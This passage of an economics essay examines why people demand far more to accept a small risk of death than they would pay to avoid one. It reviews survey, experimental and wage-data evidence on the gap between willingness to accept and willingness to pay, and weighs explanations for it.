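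Even adjusting the figure for age has been controversial. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single VSL for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. In Howard's model, age changes a person's value only modestly.

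Suppose a safety device costs each car buyer $10 and removes one micromort. At $14.20 per micromort, the benefit exceeds the cost, so a regulator could justify making the device compulsory. Buyers who value avoiding a micromort at only $5 would then have to pay for safety they would have declined. Someone who values it at $50 would have bought the device anyway, and might want further protection that the regulator considers too expensive.

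## Do people charge more to accept a risk than they pay to avoid it?

In Howard's model, the two prices for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death are within about 3% of each other. In 1980, the year Howard's paper appeared, the economist Richard Thaler published two questions that come close to testing this. In the first, the respondent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having caught a disease that kills quickly and painlessly within a week, and Thaler asks the most they would pay for a cure. In the second, researchers want volunteers to run a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the disease, with no cure for sale, and he asks the least they would accept to take part. He gave $200 and $10,000 as a typical pair of answers.

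That is 20 cents per micromort to remove the risk and $10 to accept it. Thaler reported the figures in passing, without a sample size, and the two questions describe quite different situations, receiving treatment and volunteering as a research subject. The factor of fifty is therefore only an illustration, but even a factor of five would be far more than Howard's model allows.

### Household chemicals

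A much larger survey used milder hazards. *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987) reports interviews with about 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, who already used insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. Each shopper examined a realistic but fictitious product. The interviewer then told them to assume their current product caused 15 injuries of each of two kinds per 10,000 bottles. The injuries were nonfatal and included poisoning, eye burns and lung damage from the gas that forms when cleaner mixes with bleach. The interviewer asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions, and finally what discount they would want on a version that caused one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

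| Product and injuries | Extra paid to remove five of each injury per 10,000 | Discount wanted to accept one more of each | Refused any discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide: inhalation, skin poisoning | $1.04 | $2.86 | 77% |
| Insecticide: inhalation, child poisoning | $1.84 | $3.19 | 68% |
| Cleaner: gassing, eye burns | $0.65 | $5.52 | 62% |
| Cleaner: gassing, child poisoning | $0.99 | $1.28 | 74% |

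The discounts are averages among the shoppers who named one. Per unit of risk, they are 6 to 42 times what shoppers would pay for a reduction. Part of this gap comes from dividing the payments by five, because what shoppers would pay did not rise much with the size of the reduction. Those without young children would pay $1.04 to remove five insecticide injuries of each kind and only $1.37 to remove ten. If they would also have paid $1.04 to remove just one, the discount of $2.86 would be less than three times the payment. On the same assumption, the two sums for the last product in the table would be fairly close.

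The refusals are harder to explain. Interviewers asked shoppers who turned down even a free bottle how much they would have to be paid to use it, and most still named no sum. In a trial run with five extra injuries of each kind, almost everyone refused. Yet the amounts shoppers would pay for safer versions implied a value of only $610 to $2,860 per injury avoided.

### A pill from a pile of a billion

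*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) describes an extreme version of the black pill experiment, which Olivier Chanel ran in 1998 and repeated in 2009. He asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and a payment of $220,000 for swallowing one. About half refused in 1998. The man in Howard's base case would want about a quarter of a cent to accept this risk, which is a thousandth of a micromort. By Howard's figures for 1966, motor vehicles exposed the average American to that much risk every two minutes.

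Blasco and Chichilnisky show that risk aversion alone could explain a refusal at these odds, but only if it were very strong. In the simplified version of Howard's model, a man who consumes $20,000 a year turns down the $220,000 only if his risk tolerance is below about $965. Hardly anyone behaves as if their risk tolerance were that low. Such a man would also refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $670 a year, however much he could win, and he would pay about $200,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

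Some people said they would refuse however large the pile was. Expected utility theory can't explain their refusal, because as the chance of death shrinks towards zero, the offer becomes as good as being alive with $220,000 more. Blasco and Chichilnisky propose a formula that gives the worst outcome a fixed weight however unlikely it is, but their calculation treats refusing as perfectly safe. Anyone who refuses still has some chance of dying that day, so the fixed weight should apply to both options, and the formula would again favour accepting the money. The refusers may have disbelieved the odds, or disliked the idea of swallowing anything from a pile that contains poison. The experiment shows how much people can demand to accept a tiny risk, but since it had no matching white pill, it doesn't measure the gap between that price and what they would pay to avoid the risk.

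### The gap across many goods

Researchers have compared buying and selling prices for hundreds of goods, from coffee mugs to wetlands. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, Horowitz and McConnell (2002) found that the ratio of selling price to buying price was highest for goods that people don't normally trade, lower for ordinary private goods and lowest in experiments with forms of money. The mean ratio in their review was about 7. Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong (2012), in *Gain and loss domains and the choice of welfare measure*, put the median at a little over 2.5, so a minority of very large ratios must have pulled up the mean.

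Tunçel and Hammitt's 2014 meta-analysis found a ratio of 3.28 overall and 5.09 for health and safety. The gap was smaller when people had experience of valuing the good in real markets, and it did not come only from hypothetical questions or weak survey methods. For healthcare, Rotteveel and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing healthcare goods and services*, found a lower ratio of 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.02) after adjusting for characteristics such as sex and income. Their result depends heavily on how they treat answers of zero. A person who would pay nothing has no finite ratio, so an analyst has to drop the answer or replace it with a small number.

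These averages mix small changes with large ones, and few of the goods resemble a micromort. But they show that selling prices are normally well above buying prices in surveys and experiments, including those with real money.

### Men who changed jobs

*Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2014) found no significant difference between the selling and buying prices of safety in wage data. It followed 2,036 American men between 1993 and 2001 and matched each man's industry and occupation to official counts of deaths at work. The average risk was about 60 micromorts a year. A man who moves to a more dangerous job for higher pay is selling safety, and one who takes a pay cut for a safer job is buying it. If the selling price were seven times the buying price, and if wages measured the selling price, governments that base their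 VSL on wages would have to cut a $7 million figure to $1 million.

In Kniesner and colleagues' preferred analysis, men who moved to more dangerous jobs gained $6.50 per micromort, and men who moved to safer ones gave up $6.60. This analysis compares changes in wage growth, because some men's pay rises faster than others' whatever job they hold. When they averaged the death rates over three years to reduce random variation, men who moved to safer jobs gave up $12.70 per micromort, while those who moved to more dangerous ones gained only $7.10.

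None of these differences is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of selling price to buying price runs from below zero to 2.83 with annual death rates, and to 1.42 with three-year averages. Simpler comparisons of wages before and after a move don't rule out a ratio of 5. The study is therefore good evidence against a fifty-fold gap among job changers, but weaker evidence against a twofold gap.

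Kniesner and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers might differ from survey respondents. Workers choose between jobs repeatedly, with a lot at stake, and can learn a job's dangers by doing it. They can also move to either a safer or a riskier job, so they may not think of themselves as only buyers or only sellers. And they exchange one small risk for another, whereas someone who sells a mug goes from certainly owning it to certainly not owning it. This last reason can't explain why workers might differ from the shoppers in the chemical survey, who also compared one small risk with another.

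Another reason is that only some workers change jobs. Suppose employers pay $8 for each extra micromort. A worker who would pay at most $5 to avoid one and wants at least $15 to accept one will stay put. The men who move to riskier jobs are those who would accept $8 or less, and the men who move to safer jobs are those who would pay $8 or more. Both groups trade at $8, even if most workers have a three-fold gap. Kniesner and colleagues do allow for the fact that movers must have liked the offers they took, which should make the gap look wider than it is. But they compare men who took on risk with different men who reduced it, and wage records don't show both prices for any one man.

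### What happens to the gap as the risk shrinks

Two of the explanations for the gap imply that it should disappear at small risks. One is wealth, which limits what a buyer can pay but hardly matters when the price is a few dollars. The other is the lack of substitutes, which Michael Hanemann analysed in 1991. If nothing a person could buy would make up for losing something, no payment may be enough to make them give it up, while their buying price still can't exceed their means. In the standard approximation,

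gap / price ≈ (price / income) × (η / σ),

where η is the income elasticity of demand for the good and σ measures how easily other goods can replace it. This fits the high ratios for goods without markets, and it fits the infinite price of a black pill certain to kill. But even if η/σ were 100, someone with an income of $20,000 and a price of $3 would have a gap of only 1.5%. Neither wealth nor a lack of substitutes can produce what the shoppers said about insecticide.

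Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain is enjoyed, is the usual reason for expecting a kink in the utility curve. Kniesner and colleagues apply this to wages. If a pay cut causes an extra utility loss of λ times the ordinary loss, the ratio of selling to buying price is (1 − p + λ)/(1 − p), which is close to 1 + λ for any small risk p. An extra dislike of any increase in danger raises the selling price in a similar way. If each effect alone doubles the ratio, a person with both will ask four times what they would pay. Viscusi and colleagues preferred an explanation based on perception, in which people exaggerate any increase from the level of risk they are used to, which has much the same effect at small risks.

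The evidence for loss aversion as the cause is mixed. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues offered 4,000 American adults lotteries with real payments. They found the usual gap, but it had little relation to how loss-averse people were in other gambles. People's buying and selling prices were also at best weakly correlated, whereas Howard's model implies a very strong correlation at small risks, because each person has the same price for accepting a risk as for avoiding it. Money lotteries are closer to his pills than mugs are, though they carry no risk of death. Finite loss aversion also doesn't explain the shoppers' refusals, since it should lead people to name a high price rather than reject every price.

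A person may also have no exact price. Economists and philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Someone might be sure that avoiding a micromort is worth more than $10 and less than $100 to them but have no view on the sums in between. They would pay no more than $10 to avoid a micromort and accept one only for at least $100, and this range per micromort need not narrow as the risk shrinks. Offering them a choice between receiving $50 and removing one micromort could help distinguish this from loss aversion. Both options are gains, so loss aversion gives no reason to hesitate, but a person without a clear price still would. *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (1993), a law review article, includes a related idea, uncertainty about one's own values, among its explanations. Such uncertainty would also help explain why experience in real markets reduces the gap.

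Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap arises because people misunderstand the task. For example, sellers are used to asking for more than they would accept, and may do so even when it can't help them. Plott and Zeiler trained their subjects thoroughly, let them practise, and found no gap for mugs. Kniesner and colleagues cite the result as holding for lotteries too. But in 2011 Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden pointed out that lottery data from the same experiments, which the 2005 article had not reported, did show a gap. In their own new experiments, they again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. Plott and Zeiler replied that the lottery rounds were for training and unsuitable for testing the theory. Since a black pill is a lottery, the new experiments are evidence against the idea that clear instructions would make Howard's two prices equal.

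### Whether the gap is a mistake

Suppose someone would pay at most $10 to remove a micromort and wants at least $100 to accept one. A trader couldn't profit by repeatedly removing and restoring this risk, because each round would bring in at most $10 and cost at least $100. The trader could profit repeatedly only if the person would pay more to remove a risk than they ask to accept it.

The gap can still leave this person worse off. They turn down $50 to accept one micromort, then later decline to pay $30 to remove two, because removing each is worth only $10 to them. Taking both deals would have left them $20 richer and one micromort safer. Anyone with a single price between $15 and $50 per micromort would have taken both.

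The person would probably have noticed this if the offers had arrived together. But such offers usually arrive separately, and someone considering the $50 can't know that a cheap way to reduce risk will turn up later. Over a lifetime, though, people make many such choices, about tyres, ladders, smoke alarms and overtime on a building site. Someone who applies prices of $10 and $100 to all of them can expect to end up poorer and less safe than they needed to be.

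How irrational this is depends on what causes the gap. If people misunderstood the question, their answers were mistakes they would want to correct. If they have no exact price, each refusal is reasonable on its own, and they can avoid the loss by remembering what they have already turned down. Loss aversion is harder to judge. A price may properly include the lasting pain of a loss, but few people still feel the loss of $30 a month later.

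Another defence of charging more to accept a risk is that causing a risk may be morally worse than failing to remove one. A parent might ask more to accept a more poisonous insecticide than they would pay for a safer one, because accepting it would add to the danger their child already faces. The chemical survey gives little evidence that this explains the refusals. Households with young children, who were considering the risk of child poisoning, refused the riskier cleaner more often than other households but refused the riskier insecticide less often. The defence is also weaker for Howard's pills, because the choice endangers only the person making it.

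When somebody else imposes the risk, Howard's rule on consent requires using the selling price, so a factory would have to pay such a person $100 for an extra micromort, even though they would pay only $10 to be rid of one. Knetsch and colleagues apply similar reasoning to repairs. If a road is blocked, they argue, the value of clearing it is what its users would accept to leave it blocked, not what they would pay to reopen it. Similarly, the value of removing the solvent from Westchester County's wells would be what residents would accept to go on drinking it. If officials instead asked what residents would pay for clean water, they could reject a clean-up even though the residents would never have agreed to the pollution for any amount the county could afford.
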